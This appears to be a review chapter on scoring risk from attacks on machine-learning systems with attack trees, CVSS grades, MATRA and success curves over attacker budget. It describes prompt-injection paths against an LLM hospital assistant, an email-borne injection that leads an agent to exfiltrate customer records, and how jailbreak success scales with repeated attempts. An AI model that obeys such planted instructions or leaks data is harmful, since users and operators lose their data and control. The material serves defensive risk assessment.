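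Yamaguchi and Aoki also compared defences for the clothing classifier. They repeated the attacks on a classifier with adversarial training. To represent an obstacle to building a copy, they trained the copy model on half as much data and measured again. They represented harder access by halving the probability of the step that gives the attacker query access. Finally, they modelled a query limit. The black-box attack with the fewest queries needed 50, so they assumed the system blocks any account that sends more, and set the probability of every method that needs more than 50 to zero.

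| Defence | Probability at the root | Relative to no defence | Change in the tree |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.05 × 10⁻³ | 1 | |
| Adversarial training | 1.58 × 10⁻³ | 1.50 | new error rates |
| Harder copy training | 1.04 × 10⁻³ | 0.99 | new error rates on the copy route |
| Harder query access | 5.38 × 10⁻⁴ | 0.51 | one assumed value halved |
| Query limit | 2.79 × 10⁻⁵ | 0.027 | some leaves set to zero |
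| Adversarial training and harder access | 7.95 × 10⁻⁴ | 0.76 | new error rates, one value halved |
| Adversarial training and query limit | 1.31 × 10⁻⁵ | 0.012 | new error rates, some leaves set to zero |

Adversarial training worked as intended against white-box attacks and against most attacks prepared on a copy, whose error rates fell to zero. But one method that queries the live model became more successful. Because the query route was already the easiest, this increase outweighed the gains on the other routes and raised the total probability by half. A query limit removes the query route from the sum, and adversarial training then cuts the remaining probability by more than half, from 2.79 × 10⁻⁵ to 1.31 × 10⁻⁵.

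The result depends on the attack route, which is a good reason to measure error rates. An analyst who used a single leaf called "evade the classifier" and relied on an expert's opinion of adversarial training would have missed this dependence.

### What the assumed values contribute

The size of the root probability, 1.05 × 10⁻³, comes mostly from assumptions. Yamaguchi and Aoki report a value of 0.56 for SimBA's leaf in the clothing tree, with 100 queries. The calculation multiplies this value by the weights and the probabilities of conventional steps, which makes it more than 500 times smaller at the root. If SimBA had fooled the classifier on every image, its leaf would have been 0.9, but the probability of a scenario with two conventional steps can vary a hundredfold within the assumed range, from 0.01 × 0.01 to 0.1 × 0.1.

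Some of the assumed values also look low, since anyone can open an account with an online shop and public collections of clothing photographs exist. In the worked example, the copy route has a probability of 0.000216 because its three conventional steps multiply to 0.0004. If the attacker were certain to learn enough about the model and to find a dataset, those steps would multiply to 0.05, the probability of the access step, and the copy route would rise to 0.54 × 0.05 = 0.027. It would then be more likely than the query route, with every error rate unchanged.

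Comparing the three systems has the same problem. The root value of the clothing tree is about 20 times that of the road-sign tree and about 120 times that of the pneumonia tree. Some of this gap may come from real differences between the classifiers, but the trees also differ in their weights and in the number of conventional steps, and each extra step divides a scenario's value by at least ten.

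It is also unclear what a combined probability of one in a thousand refers to, because the leaves use different units. An error rate is a share of test images, while a probability from annual crime reports is a chance per year. Multiplying them gives neither the chance that an attacker succeeds with one image nor the chance that someone breaks the system this year. An analyst can solve this by choosing one unit for the whole tree, such as one attacker's attempt with one image, and estimating the probability of each conventional step for that attempt.

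Ease of use has a similar weakness. Yamaguchi and Aoki describe it as the frequency of an attack, which reflects how hard the method is to use. For a population of attackers, a value of 0.7 could mean that seven in ten get the code running. For a competent attacker, the factor should be 1, since someone who has adapted the code once can use it as often as they like.

### Two kinds of attacker in one tree

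Yamaguchi and Aoki take the maximum over the list of methods because they assume that attackers choose the most successful one. At the attribute nodes, they use a weighted average instead, as if attackers picked their route at random in fixed proportions. But an attacker who knows the methods well enough to choose the best one would presumably choose the best route too.

An average of this kind can fall when attackers gain an option. Suppose the query route, at 0.0225, is the only way to attack a system, so the root is also 0.0225. The analyst then learns that attackers could build a copy model, and adds that route at 0.000216 with a weight of 0.3. The root falls to 0.7 × 0.0225 + 0.3 × 0.000216, or about 0.016. The system looks safer even though attackers still have the query route and have gained another. Adding a child never lowers the result under either of the usual rules for an OR node.

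The weighted average also makes the query limit look more effective than it is. After the limit blocks the query methods, the blocked branch keeps its weight of 0.6, as if most attackers kept trying it and failing. If those attackers moved to the other routes in proportion to their weights, the remaining probability could be up to 2.5 times as high, or about 7 × 10⁻⁵. The limit would then reduce the total to one fifteenth, compared with the one thirty-seventh that Yamaguchi and Aoki report. This still assumes that the attacker can't get round the limit, for example by spreading the queries over several accounts.

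An insurer that covers thousands of similar systems may care about the typical attack, so an average over attackers, weighted by observed frequencies, can be the right quantity. The operator of a single system who expects a determined attacker needs the maximum at every OR node. Either approach gives a consistent tree as long as the analyst applies it to both methods and routes.

### What fifty images can show

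Even the measured error rates are uncertain. In the clothing classifier's tree, SimBA's leaf is 0.56. The tree's methods come from ART and have an ease of use of 0.9, so dividing by 0.9 gives an error rate of about 0.62, or 31 of the 50 images. Another 50 images would probably have given a somewhat different count. Researchers usually express this uncertainty as a 95% confidence interval, calculated by a method whose intervals contain the true rate in about 95 of 100 repetitions of the experiment. For 31 out of 50, the interval runs from roughly 0.48 to 0.74.

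*Where Can We Fool the Model's Mind?* (2026), which tests attacks on commercial models that accept images and text, uses Wilson's formula to calculate confidence intervals for success rates. The paper chose this formula because it works for small samples and for rates near 0 or 1. One attack succeeded in 85% of 100 test cases, with an interval of 76.7% to 90.7%, so its lead of one percentage point over a rival attack on that model means little. On another model, the lead was between 44 and 61 points and the intervals did not overlap.

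In the clothing tree, the query limit removes about 97% of the total, so the query route accounts for nearly all of the root probability of 1.05 × 10⁻³. If SimBA is the best method throughout that route, its sampling error alone lets the root range from about 0.8 × 10⁻³ to 1.25 × 10⁻³. The reduction from the query limit is much larger than this uncertainty, but the 1% reduction from harder copy training is much smaller. Harder copy training could not have lowered the total by more than about 3%, because the routes it affects make up only that share.

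The rise after adversarial training is better supported. To lift the total by half, the best query method would have needed an error rate of about 0.95, or 47 or 48 images out of 50. The interval for 47 out of 50 runs from 0.84 to 0.98, well above the interval for 31, so sampling error among the images is unlikely to explain the rise. However, Yamaguchi and Aoki don't report how much the result varies between training runs. A second classifier with adversarial training might behave differently, and testing more images on the first wouldn't show whether it does.

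A leaf probability of zero needs particular care because it makes the product for the whole route zero. After adversarial training, most of the methods that use a copy model had an error rate of zero. But if a method fails on all 50 images, its true success rate could still be as high as about 7%. The simpler textbook formula, which adds and subtracts a multiple of the estimated standard error, would miss this uncertainty because it gives an interval from 0 to 0. An analyst can enter the upper end of Wilson's interval on the leaf and see whether the conclusion changes.

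Taking the maximum adds a bias in the other direction. Suppose five methods each have a true error rate of 0.5, and the analyst tests each on a different set of 50 images. The highest of the five measured rates will be about 0.58 on average, because the method with the highest rate is the one that got luckiest. The analyst can avoid the bias by choosing the best method on one set of images and measuring its rate on another.

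For evasion, sampling error is easy to reduce by testing more images. With about 1,000 images, the interval around 0.62 narrows to plus or minus three percentage points. An attack with 100 queries per image then needs 100,000 classifications, which takes little compute for a small image classifier. To compare two defences, the analyst can also test both on the same images and count those whose outcome changes, which is more sensitive than checking whether two separate intervals overlap.

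Testing on more images doesn't help if the analyst uses the wrong attack or the wrong limit on the size of the change. *Evaluating the Evaluators* (2025) points out that an attack can do well at one limit and badly at another. A classifier that withstands a weak test attack may also fail against a stronger one. The analyst should therefore record the attack method, the limit and the number of queries in the leaf, next to the error rate and its interval.

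### Whether comparisons escape the problem

Yamaguchi and Aoki answer doubts about the size of their figures by treating the probability at the root as an indication of how vulnerable a system is, and by recalculating it to compare defences. If the assumed values stay the same before and after a defence, they might seem to have no effect on the comparison.

Within a single scenario, an analyst can calculate a defence's relative effect from measured error rates, without crime statistics. If a defence lowers the best attack method's error rate from 0.6 to 0.3, the scenario's value halves, whatever the conventional steps and weights are.

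Across scenarios, the assumed values determine how much weight each route gets. Adversarial training added about 5.5 × 10⁻⁴ to the probability of the query route and subtracted about 1.5 × 10⁻⁵ from that of the others, so the conclusion against it would reverse if the other routes were about 37 times as likely relative to the query route. Different assumptions could produce a change that large. In the worked example, the two conventional steps that only the copy route needs make it 125 times less likely than it would be if they were certain to succeed. An analyst who regards both steps as easy could therefore reach the opposite conclusion about adversarial training from the same error rates.

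The defences with the largest individual effects depend least on measurement. Halving the access probability halves the contribution of a route that supplies 97% of the total, so arithmetic alone gives a result close to one half. The query limit gives 0.027 because the analysts set the blocked methods to zero. Measured error rates helped determine which methods the limit would catch and how many queries each needed, but nobody tested an actual limit. New error rates changed only the rows with adversarial training or harder copy training.

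An analyst can keep most of the benefit by reporting the routes separately, without assigning them weights. For the clothing classifier, the analyst would report that adversarial training blocks the white-box attacks and most attacks developed on a copy of the model, but makes the best query attack more successful. The operator can then consider which attackers the system faces and whether a query limit is practical.

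### Measured rates beyond evasion

Yamaguchi and Aoki leave poisoning and extraction for later work. An analyst can measure them in the same way, though each trial takes longer. In *RMF*, a framework for measuring the risk of attacks on machine learning, Schröder and Breier (2024) ran a small-scale trial, using ART to plant a backdoor in a road-sign classifier by poisoning half of its training data. Accuracy was 0.94 with the original data and 0.06 with the poisoned data. Training and attack together took 1,037 seconds (about 17 minutes) on a computer with an ordinary graphics card.

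At that speed, fifty training runs would take about 14 hours and give a success rate for a poisoning leaf, with the same sampling error as a rate measured on fifty images. An operator of a small classifier could do this, but would also have to repeat the runs with smaller shares of poisoned data, since few attackers control half of a training set.

Schröder and Breier also tried to reduce the attacker's effort to one value and concluded they couldn't. Seconds, hardware use and the number of steps have no common scale, so the two researchers report these measures separately from the damage. Yamaguchi and Aoki's factor of 0.9 or 0.7 for ease of use compresses the same kind of information into one number. A tree doesn't require this compression, because a leaf can have separate values for cost and duration.

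*FRAME* (Shapira, Shigol and Shabtai, 2025), an automated tool for ranking attacks on machine-learning systems, combines success rates with feasibility but does not use a tree. The system's owner answers questions about what a particular attacker could do, such as altering the training data or seeing the model's confidence scores. The tool converts the answers to values between 0 and 1 and multiplies those that matter for each attack. It then takes the logarithm of each product and rescales the results so that the most feasible attack gets 1 and the least feasible gets 0. To get an attack's likelihood, it multiplies this rescaled value by a success rate from published experiments on similar systems.

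The rescaled values are easier to read and can rank attacks on one system, but they can't serve as probabilities in a tree. Suppose three attacks have feasibility products of 0.5, 0.05 and 0.005. Their rescaled values are 1, 0.5 and 0. A tenfold difference in feasibility becomes a twofold difference in likelihood, and the attack at 0.005 gets a likelihood of zero even if it works every time. Adding an even less feasible attack to the list would raise that value above zero, though neither the attack at 0.005 nor the system had changed.

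## The case for coarse scores instead of probabilities

Teams make many security decisions while they are still choosing components, before they have a finished model to attack. They can't measure error rates yet, so a probability on a leaf would be a guess. In *Where Do LLM-based Systems Break?*, Nagaraja and Bahsi (2026) instead grade each step on a standard scale and use the grades to rank the attacker's paths. A development team mainly needs to know which path to block first, and a correct ranking is enough for that.

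Yamaguchi and Aoki's trees give some support to coarse scores, because the size of their results depended largely on assumed values for conventional steps. An analyst who enters 0.05 as the probability of getting access to a model claims a precision that nobody has. A grade such as "high complexity" implies less precision, and a colleague can check it against a written definition.

### Exploitability from four factors

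Security teams rate flaws in software with the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), a standard that an association of incident-response teams called FIRST maintains. One part of it, exploitability, expresses how easily an attacker can use a flaw. The analyst grades four factors, looks up the weight of each grade and multiplies:

E = 8.22 × AV × AC × PR × UI

| Factor | What the analyst asks | Grades and weights |
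|---|---|---|
| Attack vector (AV) | From where can the attacker reach the flaw? | any network 0.85, neighbouring network 0.62, the machine itself 0.55, physical contact 0.20 |
| Attack complexity (AC) | Does the attack need special conditions, such as exact timing? | low 0.77, high 0.44 |
| Privileges required (PR) | What kind of account does the attacker need? | none 0.85, ordinary 0.62, administrator 0.27 |
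| User interaction (UI) | Must somebody else click or open something? | no 0.85, yes 0.62 |

A flaw that anyone can exploit over the internet, without an account or a victim's help, gets the highest possible CVSS exploitability score, 8.22 × 0.85 × 0.77 × 0.85 × 0.85 = 3.89. The weights rest on expert opinion. Critics have objected that the full CVSS equation has unintuitive features that the specification does not justify. *Measuring the Common Vulnerability Scoring System Base Score Equation* (Mell, Spring and colleagues) examined whether the equation reflects the opinion of the experts who maintain it.

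To grade a leaf, Nagaraja and Bahsi look for a published vulnerability that resembles the step and copy its grades. If several fit, they take the one that is easiest to exploit. If none fits, as with some attacks on language models, they adapt the grades of a similar vulnerability and write down their reasons. They prefer CVSS to simpler scales because it lets them reuse public data on real vulnerabilities.

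The copied grades, however, describe a flaw in another product. FIRST's *User Guide* (2019) for CVSS version 3.1 explains that the base metrics, which include these four factors, represent qualities of a vulnerability that stay constant over time and across users' environments. These metrics can't show whether the system still being designed will contain such a flaw.

### A hospital assistant

Nagaraja and Bahsi apply the method to a healthcare assistant built on a language model. The assistant answers questions from patients and clinicians, reads health records, and calls outside tools such as translators and medical knowledge bases. An orchestrator plans these tasks and passes data between the components. The attacker has three possible goals, each with its own tree: interfering with medical procedures, leaking health records, and blocking access to them.

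Every path is a SAND node in which the attacker first gains a foothold, which Nagaraja and Bahsi call a precondition, and then executes the attack. An OR node takes the maximum of its children's scores, because the attacker picks the easiest option. AND and SAND nodes take the minimum, because the attacker must complete every step, including the hardest. Damage is added only at the root, because a step such as hijacking a user's session appears in several trees, and adding its damage at every level would count the same harm repeatedly.

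Preconditions that are easy to meet may make execution easier too, so the execution step takes its attack complexity from a majority vote among the preconditions. It gets low complexity if most of them have low complexity, and high complexity otherwise, including in a tie. Its other three factors stay the same.

In the branch for prompt injection, the attacker puts instructions into the text that the language model reads, so that it follows them instead of its operator's. The attacker first needs control over what reaches the model. Nagaraja and Bahsi list five ways, all of them possible over a network:

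| Precondition | Complexity | Account needed | Victim's help | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Take over a user's device | low | none | no | 3.89 |
| Take over a user's account | low | ordinary | no | 2.84 |
| Be a malicious user | low | ordinary | no | 2.84 |
| Intercept the web session | high | none | no | 2.22 |
| Steal an access key | low | ordinary | yes | 2.07 |

The maximum score is 3.89. Four of the five have low complexity, so execution does too. The attacker can type the instructions directly or hide them in a source that the assistant consults. Both variants score 3.89, so the path scores min(3.89, 3.89) = 3.89.

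At the root, the analyst grades the damage to confidentiality, integrity and availability. Nagaraja and Bahsi give integrity 0.56, the weight for high damage, and give the other two zero. CVSS multiplies the combined damage by 6.42, which gives 3.60 here, adds the exploitability and rounds up to one decimal place. The resulting base score is 7.5, which is in the CVSS "high" band.

### Comparing defences

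Defences change the grades on leaves. Multi-factor login, for instance, raises the grade for the privileges an account thief needs from ordinary to administrator, which lowers that leaf's score from 2.84 to 1.23. Defeating a second login factor doesn't require an administrator account, but Nagaraja and Bahsi use the grade to represent a difficulty for which CVSS has no separate factor.

They compare four sets of defences on the prompt-injection path:

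| Defences | Preconditions | Execution | Path | Base score | Cost level |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.89 | 3.89 | 3.89 | 7.5 | |
| Tie sessions to known devices | 2.84 | 3.89 | 2.84 | 6.5 | 3 |
| Harden all five preconditions | 1.62 | 2.22 | 1.62 | 5.3 | 2–3 |
| Harden execution only | 3.89 | 2.22 | 2.22 | 5.9 | 1–3 |
| Harden all preconditions and require human approval | 1.62 | 1.62 | 1.62 | 5.3 | 2–4 |

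Securing the devices alone helps little because the attacker moves to the next easiest entry, at 2.84. Hardening execution, which means cleaning up incoming text and separating instructions from data, helps more and doesn't require changes to the login system. Requiring human approval for high-impact actions, as in the last row, leaves the path at 1.62 because the preconditions already limit it. Nagaraja and Bahsi regard this as practical guidance for avoiding redundant defenses, though they still consider human approval a useful safeguard.

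The cost column gives the range of cost levels within a set of controls, not their total, so it can't be used to compare value for money, which is one of the paper's research questions. For example, it lists hardening all five preconditions as 2–3 and hardening only one of them as 3, even though the larger set includes the same device check.

The 1.62 also depends on where the tree places indirect injection. Nagaraja and Bahsi put it behind the same five preconditions, but an attacker who hides instructions in an outside knowledge base doesn't need a user's account or device. If the analyst drew this route beside the preconditions instead of behind them, both the route and the whole path would stay at 3.89 after the hospital hardened all five.

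### Most paths at the same score

Across the three trees, 13 of the 15 paths have a base score of 7.5 before any defence. The exceptions are intercepting the web session, at 5.9, and flooding the model with prompts, at 6.5. Because 13 paths tie for first place, the ranking doesn't help a team choose which to block first.

Nagaraja and Bahsi attribute the clustering of scores to two deliberate choices. They study systems that attackers can reach over a network, usually without an account or a victim's help, and they give every goal high damage in exactly one dimension. CVSS also has few grades, and its rounding merges nearby values. They argue that the trees make up for this by showing where each path is weak, and that the change in a path's score after a defence matters more than the score itself.

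Under these choices, 7.5 is also the highest possible score, because no path can exceed 3.60 + 3.89. The maximum rule pushes paths towards it, since one easy leaf among many alternatives is enough, so the more thoroughly an analyst lists the alternatives, the more paths will reach the top score. Defences spread the scores out again, but only a little. For orchestrator errors, the same four kinds of defence give path scores of 2.84, 1.62, 1.62 and 1.62, which match those for prompt injection except when only execution is hardened.

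*On the Validity of Traditional Vulnerability Scoring Systems for Adversarial Attacks* (Mansour Bahar and Wazan, 2024) had already reported this lack of variation. The researchers had three language models score 56 attacks on language models, including poisoning, evasion and model extraction, with CVSS and three other rating schemes, and checked the models' reasoning. The scores varied little between attacks, especially on factors with a fixed set of grades, as in CVSS. In a trial on nine known software flaws, the models matched the official CVSS grades exactly for seven, though they may have seen those public records in training.

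Nagaraja and Bahsi reply that CVSS separates attacks better when an analyst scores whole paths instead of isolated attacks, but their own undefended paths don't support this. They also suggest that CVSS 4.0, which has more detailed factors, would fit language models better. *SkillVetBench* (2026), a method for rating add-ons to AI agents, uses CVSS 4.0 but adds a second score, because CVSS has no metric for how easily someone can hijack a model's instructions or for how an attack grows as it passes from one add-on to the next.

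For evasion, poisoning and extraction, the main thing missing from a CVSS exploitability score is the success rate. In the marketplace tree, an altered photo had a 0.05 chance of passing, and a photo prepared on a good copy of the classifier had a 0.3 chance. Both attacks need only an ordinary seller account, so both score 2.84 if the analyst grades their complexity as low. The analyst can grade one of them as high complexity instead, which lowers its score to 1.62, but there is no grade in between. The bribe gets no score, because CVSS rates flaws in software.

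Model extraction scores 7.5 in two trees. In the tree for medical procedures, it means copying a model through repeated queries, which is one form of model tampering. In the tree for leaked records, Nagaraja and Bahsi use the term for recovering patient data that the model has memorised. Whether the model has memorised any depends on its training, and CVSS has no factor for that. The scenario therefore assumes memorisation, and the score reflects only how easily the attacker can reach and query the model.

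A query limit wouldn't change the score of this branch either. Its preconditions are an open query interface at 3.89, a missing query limit at 2.84 and weak filtering of answers at 2.07. The branch takes the maximum, so a hospital that introduced a limit would still have 3.89 from the open interface and a base score of 7.5. In Yamaguchi and Aoki's clothing tree, however, a query limit was the most effective single defence. CVSS scores the effort needed for one successful exploit and doesn't account for the number of attempts.

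### A vote among entry routes

One of Nagaraja and Bahsi's own illustrations shows a stranger effect of the rule for attack complexity. An attacker can enter by either of two low-complexity routes and then carries out an injection that requires an ordinary account. The injection scores 2.84. If the defender hardens one route, raising its complexity to high, the vote is tied. Ties count as high, so the injection's score falls to 1.62. The other route is as open as before and leads to the same injection step. If that route scores at least 2.84, the score of the whole path through it still falls from 2.84 to 1.62.

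Nagaraja and Bahsi reason that when a foothold is harder to gain, the attacker usually ends up in a more restrictive environment, which is plausible for an attacker who came in by the hardened route. They also call the treatment of ties conservative, but it is optimistic for a defender because high complexity lowers the score.

The vote also makes the score depend on how the analyst draws the tree. One route of low complexity and one of high complexity again produce a tie, and the injection scores 1.62. If the analyst splits the easy route into two leaves, say phishing for a password and phishing for a session token, low complexity wins the vote two to one and the score returns to 2.84. An analyst who finds another difficult route can lower the score in the same way. Yamaguchi and Aoki's weighted average had this defect too.

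A simple correction is to score each route using the execution score that applies to that route, then take the maximum. In the illustration, the unhardened route would keep the injection at 2.84. The correction changes none of the four results for prompt injection in the hospital. For example, after the hospital hardens all five preconditions, the easiest remaining entry limits the path to 1.62, whatever score the vote gives to execution.

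### Likelihood times impact

Nagaraja and Bahsi graded the same assistant by judgement in a companion paper, *Goal-Driven Risk Assessment for LLM-Powered Systems* (2026). Likelihood runs from 1 (rare) to 5 (almost certain) and depends on how much the attacker must know about medical workflows and how much technical effort the attack takes. Impact runs from 1 (no clinical harm) to 5 (life-threatening harm or failure of the whole system). Risk is likelihood multiplied by impact. They grade each risk on its most plausible path instead of averaging over all paths.

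They score four risks for interference with medical procedures. A missed or wrong diagnosis of a critical illness gets 4 × 5 = 20, a corrupted medication recommendation 4 × 4 = 16, an unauthorised procedure 3 × 4 = 12, and confusion between two patients' data 3 × 3 = 9. Prompt injection is the most likely cause of the first two because it requires no medical knowledge or special access. They lower the likelihood of an unauthorised procedure to 3 because the attacker usually also has to exploit weak controls in the orchestrator.

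These scores do give an order, unlike the row of 7.5s. However, the order of the attack paths differs between the two papers:

| Attack path | Exploitability (CVSS) | Likelihood (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | 3.89 | 4 |
| Mismanaged sessions | 3.89 | 3–4 |
| Orchestration errors | 3.89 | 2–3 |
| Model tampering | 3.89 | 2–3 |
| Intercepted web session | 2.22 | 3 |

In the companion paper, an outsider is more likely to intercept a session than to tamper with the model, because tampering requires breaking into the infrastructure first. The CVSS method puts interception last. It gives tampering the top score because a flaw in another product once made a similar step easy. Neither order has experimental support. Nagaraja and Bahsi plan to have clinicians and security practitioners review the judgements, and they name CVSS as a possible way to refine them.

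Multiplying the likelihood and impact grades creates another problem. If a likely attack gets a 4 and a rare one gets a 1, the likely attack scores four times as high at equal impact, though it might be a thousand times more likely. A rare catastrophe (1 × 5) and an almost certain nuisance (5 × 1) get the same score, and nothing in the definitions of the grades justifies treating them as equal.

### MATRA and the stolen customer records

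*MATRA* (Van hamme, Vissers and colleagues, May 2026) uses only three grades: low, moderate and high. The method starts with the harm that would matter to the business, which forms the root of the tree. The next level lists the objectives the attacker must all achieve, followed by the techniques for each objective and then the vectors, which are the concrete ways of applying a technique in this system.

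For each vector, the analyst compares the attacker's skill with the skill the vector requires and estimates the chance that the vector works despite the existing controls. A lookup table combines these two judgements into a likelihood grade. An objective takes the highest grade among its vectors, because the attacker chooses the easiest one, and the scenario takes the lowest grade among its objectives, because all of them must succeed. A second table combines the scenario's likelihood with its impact into a risk score from 1 to 9.

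Van hamme and colleagues try the method on OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent that can run commands, send messages and read email for its user. In their example, a developer who runs a small online booking service lets the agent handle customer support. A malicious customer sends an email with hidden instructions in an attachment, and the agent looks up other customers' records and sends them out. Simplified, the tree is:

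```
Customer records leave the company            (all objectives needed)
 ├─ Manipulate the agent
 │   └─ Hidden instructions in a support email
 └─ Get the data out
     ├─ Shell command that contacts a web server
     ├─ Email to the attacker
     ├─ Image address in a chat reply, which the chat program opens
     └─ Link in a chat reply, which the user must click
```

Both objectives are rated high and the impact is high, so the risk is 9. Running the agent's commands in a sandbox, an isolated environment without network access, blocks the shell command, but the risk stays at 9 because the email and chat tools run outside the sandbox. If the developer also restricts outgoing email to approved recipients and strips encoded data from web addresses in the agent's replies, the rating for getting the data out falls to low and the risk falls to 3. The first objective stays high because reading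 customers' emails is the agent's job.

Without estimating any probabilities, a team can learn that the sandbox alone doesn't protect these records and which other channels the team has to close. The final score of 3 is less reliable than the reasoning behind it. The lookup table rates a vector that the controls almost always stop as low if the attacker's skill is a moderate match for it, but as moderate if the skill is a good match. An analyst who thought this customer could easily carry out one of the steps for getting data out would therefore reach a score of 6 with the same controls in place.

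Two further scenarios concern the booking database. In one, a competitor plants instructions in a web page so that the agent runs a query heavy enough to stop the service. Limits on queries reduce that risk from 9 to 3. The other scenario needs no attacker. The developer asks the agent to cancel old unpaid bookings, and the agent omits the condition "unpaid" and cancels paid ones too. Van hamme and colleagues grade this mistake as moderately likely, which gives a risk of 6, and a read-only database account lowers it to 3. But the agent couldn't cancel any bookings with that account, and the score doesn't include this loss of function.

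### What minimum and maximum leave out

Maximum and minimum suit graded scales because they depend only on the order of the grades. The same path ranks first whether an analyst replaces low, moderate and high with 1, 2 and 3 or with 1, 10 and 100, whereas with a product the choice of numbers could change the ranking. The two rules also give equal values to equivalent drawings of a tree and, like the rule for minimum skill, still work when a step appears in two branches.

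The drawback is that the minimum and maximum rules ignore the number of steps or alternatives. If an attack requires three independent steps, each with a 0.5 chance of success, the minimum rule gives 0.5, but the chance that all three succeed is 0.5³ = 0.125. For ten independent alternatives with a 0.1 chance each, the maximum rule gives 0.1, but an attacker who tries them all has about a 0.65 chance of success.

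The two rules are exact only when the same circumstance decides every step. If an attacker is either skilled enough for all three steps or fails at all of them, adding more steps of the same difficulty doesn't protect the system. Otherwise, the minimum is too high for steps that the attacker needs together, and the maximum is too low for alternatives. In a tree with both kinds of node, an analyst therefore can't tell whether the result is too high or too low.

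Van hamme and colleagues acknowledge that their rule may underestimate risk when several moderate paths interact, and they leave a formal way of combining uncertain steps to future work. Their trees are prone to this error because they have a few objectives with many vectors under each. If an attacker must achieve two objectives, and each has ten independent vectors with a 0.1 chance of success, the rule gives 0.1, but the attacker's chance of achieving both is about 0.65 × 0.65 = 0.42.

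As a partial remedy, Van hamme and colleagues recommend considering the total exposure across all feasible vectors as well as the single easiest path. In the email case, the sandbox closes one of the four ways to get data out, which reduces the total exposure but leaves the easiest path unchanged. They give no formula for total exposure, so two analysts could read the same tree and disagree about how large the improvement is.

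The CVSS method has another inconsistency, because it multiplies the four factors within a leaf but does not multiply scores across leaves. A step that has high complexity and also needs a victim to click scores 1.62. If the analyst draws the same two obstacles as separate steps, one with high complexity (2.22) and one that needs the click (2.84), the combined score is the minimum, 2.22.

These errors can reverse the ranking of attack paths, and ranking is the only thing coarse scores are meant for. A path with three independent steps at 0.5 each scores 0.5 under the minimum rule, so it ranks above a path with a single step at 0.3. The three-step path's real chance of success is 0.125, so a team that followed the ranking would block the less dangerous path first.

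An analyst can keep the grades and still check a ranking by attaching a probability range to each grade. If moderate means a chance between 0.1 and 0.5, and low means a chance between 0.01 and 0.1, then three independent moderate steps have a joint chance between 0.001 and 0.125, which overlaps with the range of a single low step. The minimum rule would rank the moderate path first, but either path could be more likely to succeed.

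## The case for success curves over the attacker's budget

If the filter blocks a counterfeiter's altered photo, the counterfeiter can post another one for $2. An error rate or a CVSS score on the leaf doesn't show this, because both describe a single try. Some researchers therefore replace the single number with a curve that gives the probability of success for each amount of money, time or queries the attacker can spend. In *Time-Dependent Analysis of Attacks*, Arnold, Hermanns and colleagues put a curve over time on every leaf of an attack tree. They reason that an attacker with more time is more likely to succeed, and that any system can be compromised with enough time.

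### A hundred photos instead of one

In the marketplace tree, the altered photo had the lowest probability of the four routes, 0.05. This is the per-attempt probability. If every try has the same chance p, whatever happened before, the campaign probability after n tries is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

With p = 0.05 per photo, an attacker who tries fourteen photos succeeds with probability 0.51. That costs $28, while the $5,000 bribe succeeds with probability 0.5. Trying a hundred photos costs $200 and succeeds with probability 0.994, so the route least likely to succeed in the one-try tree becomes the most likely.

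The formula fails if some handbags are harder to get past the filter than others. Suppose the filter recognises half of the seller's handbags from any photo, so they never pass, and the other half pass with probability 0.1 per try. A test with one photo of each handbag still gives an average pass rate of 0.05. But the probability that at least one of a hundred photos of a randomly chosen handbag passes is 0.5 × (1 − 0.9¹⁰⁰), or about 0.5, and it is about the same for a thousand photos.

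The chances can also vary smoothly from one handbag to the next. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (2026) uses a Beta distribution for this, a standard family of distributions over the numbers from 0 to 1 with two parameters, α and β. The average chance is α / (α + β). The probability that all N tries fail, averaged over all items, is then

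Γ(α+β) / Γ(β) × Γ(β+N) / Γ(α+β+N)

where Γ is the gamma function, which extends the factorial to fractions. For large N, this is close to a constant times N^−α. With α = 0.5 and β = 9.5, the average chance per try is again 0.05, and the three assumptions compare as follows:

| Photos of one handbag | Cost | Every handbag at 0.05 | Half at 0, half at 0.1 | Beta distribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
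| 1 | $2 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| 10 | $20 | 0.40 | 0.33 | 0.31 |
| 20 | $40 | 0.64 | 0.44 | 0.44 |
| 100 | $200 | 0.994 | 0.50 | 0.71 |
| 1,000 | $2,000 | above 0.999 | 0.50 | 0.90 |

If every handbag has the same chance, another fourteen photos always halve the probability of failure. Under this Beta distribution, halving it takes about four times as many photos.

The analyst also has to decide whether the attacker needs one particular item to pass or just any item. In the case where half the handbags never pass, a seller with ten different handbags could post ten photos of each. Each handbag gets through with probability 0.33, and if their outcomes are independent, at least one gets through with probability 0.98. With a hundred photos of a single handbag, the probability was 0.5.

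Some attackers learn from each failure, so their chances improve from one try to the next. SimBA, an attack in Yamaguchi and Aoki's clothing tree, works this way. Its first query is almost certain to fail, but its hundredth may succeed. Its success probability of 0.56 at 100 queries is one point on a curve. With the whole curve, Yamaguchi and Aoki could have read off the probability at their limit of 50 queries instead of setting it to zero.

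### What repeated sampling of language models shows

Language models are convenient for measuring such curves because a model usually answers the same prompt differently each time. *Large Language Monkeys*, by Brown and colleagues (2024), counted how often models solved problems within a given number of attempts. Hughes and colleagues (2024) did the same for jailbreaks, which are inputs that get a model to produce answers its developer trained it to refuse. Both found that −log S(k) falls as a power of k, where S(k) is the average success rate within k attempts. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) tries to explain this pattern.

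These curves do not follow the independence formula with one common chance, under which −log S(k) would soon fall exponentially. If −log S(k) instead falls as a power law with an illustrative exponent of one half, a first-attempt success rate of 0.05 rises to 0.39 after ten attempts, 0.74 after a hundred and 0.91 after a thousand, close to the Beta column in the table.

The average failure rate can follow a power law in the number of attempts k even when attempts on each prompt are independent and the failure rate on each prompt falls exponentially. After k attempts, most of the remaining failures are on prompts whose chance of success per attempt is below about 1/k. If the share of such prompts shrinks as a power of 1/k, so does the average failure rate. The power law describes the mixture of easy and hard prompts, so an analyst can't use the average curve to set the leaf value for one specific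 goal.

Researchers disagree about how the curves continue. *Jailbreak Scaling Laws for Large Language Models* (2026) presents a model borrowed from physics in which success grows polynomially in some conditions and exponentially in others. The model represents the strength of the prompt injection as a "misalignment field". *Escaping Alignment* (2026) disputes both the clean power law and the crossover to exponential growth, and finds the apparent crossover consistent with an effect of limited dataset size.

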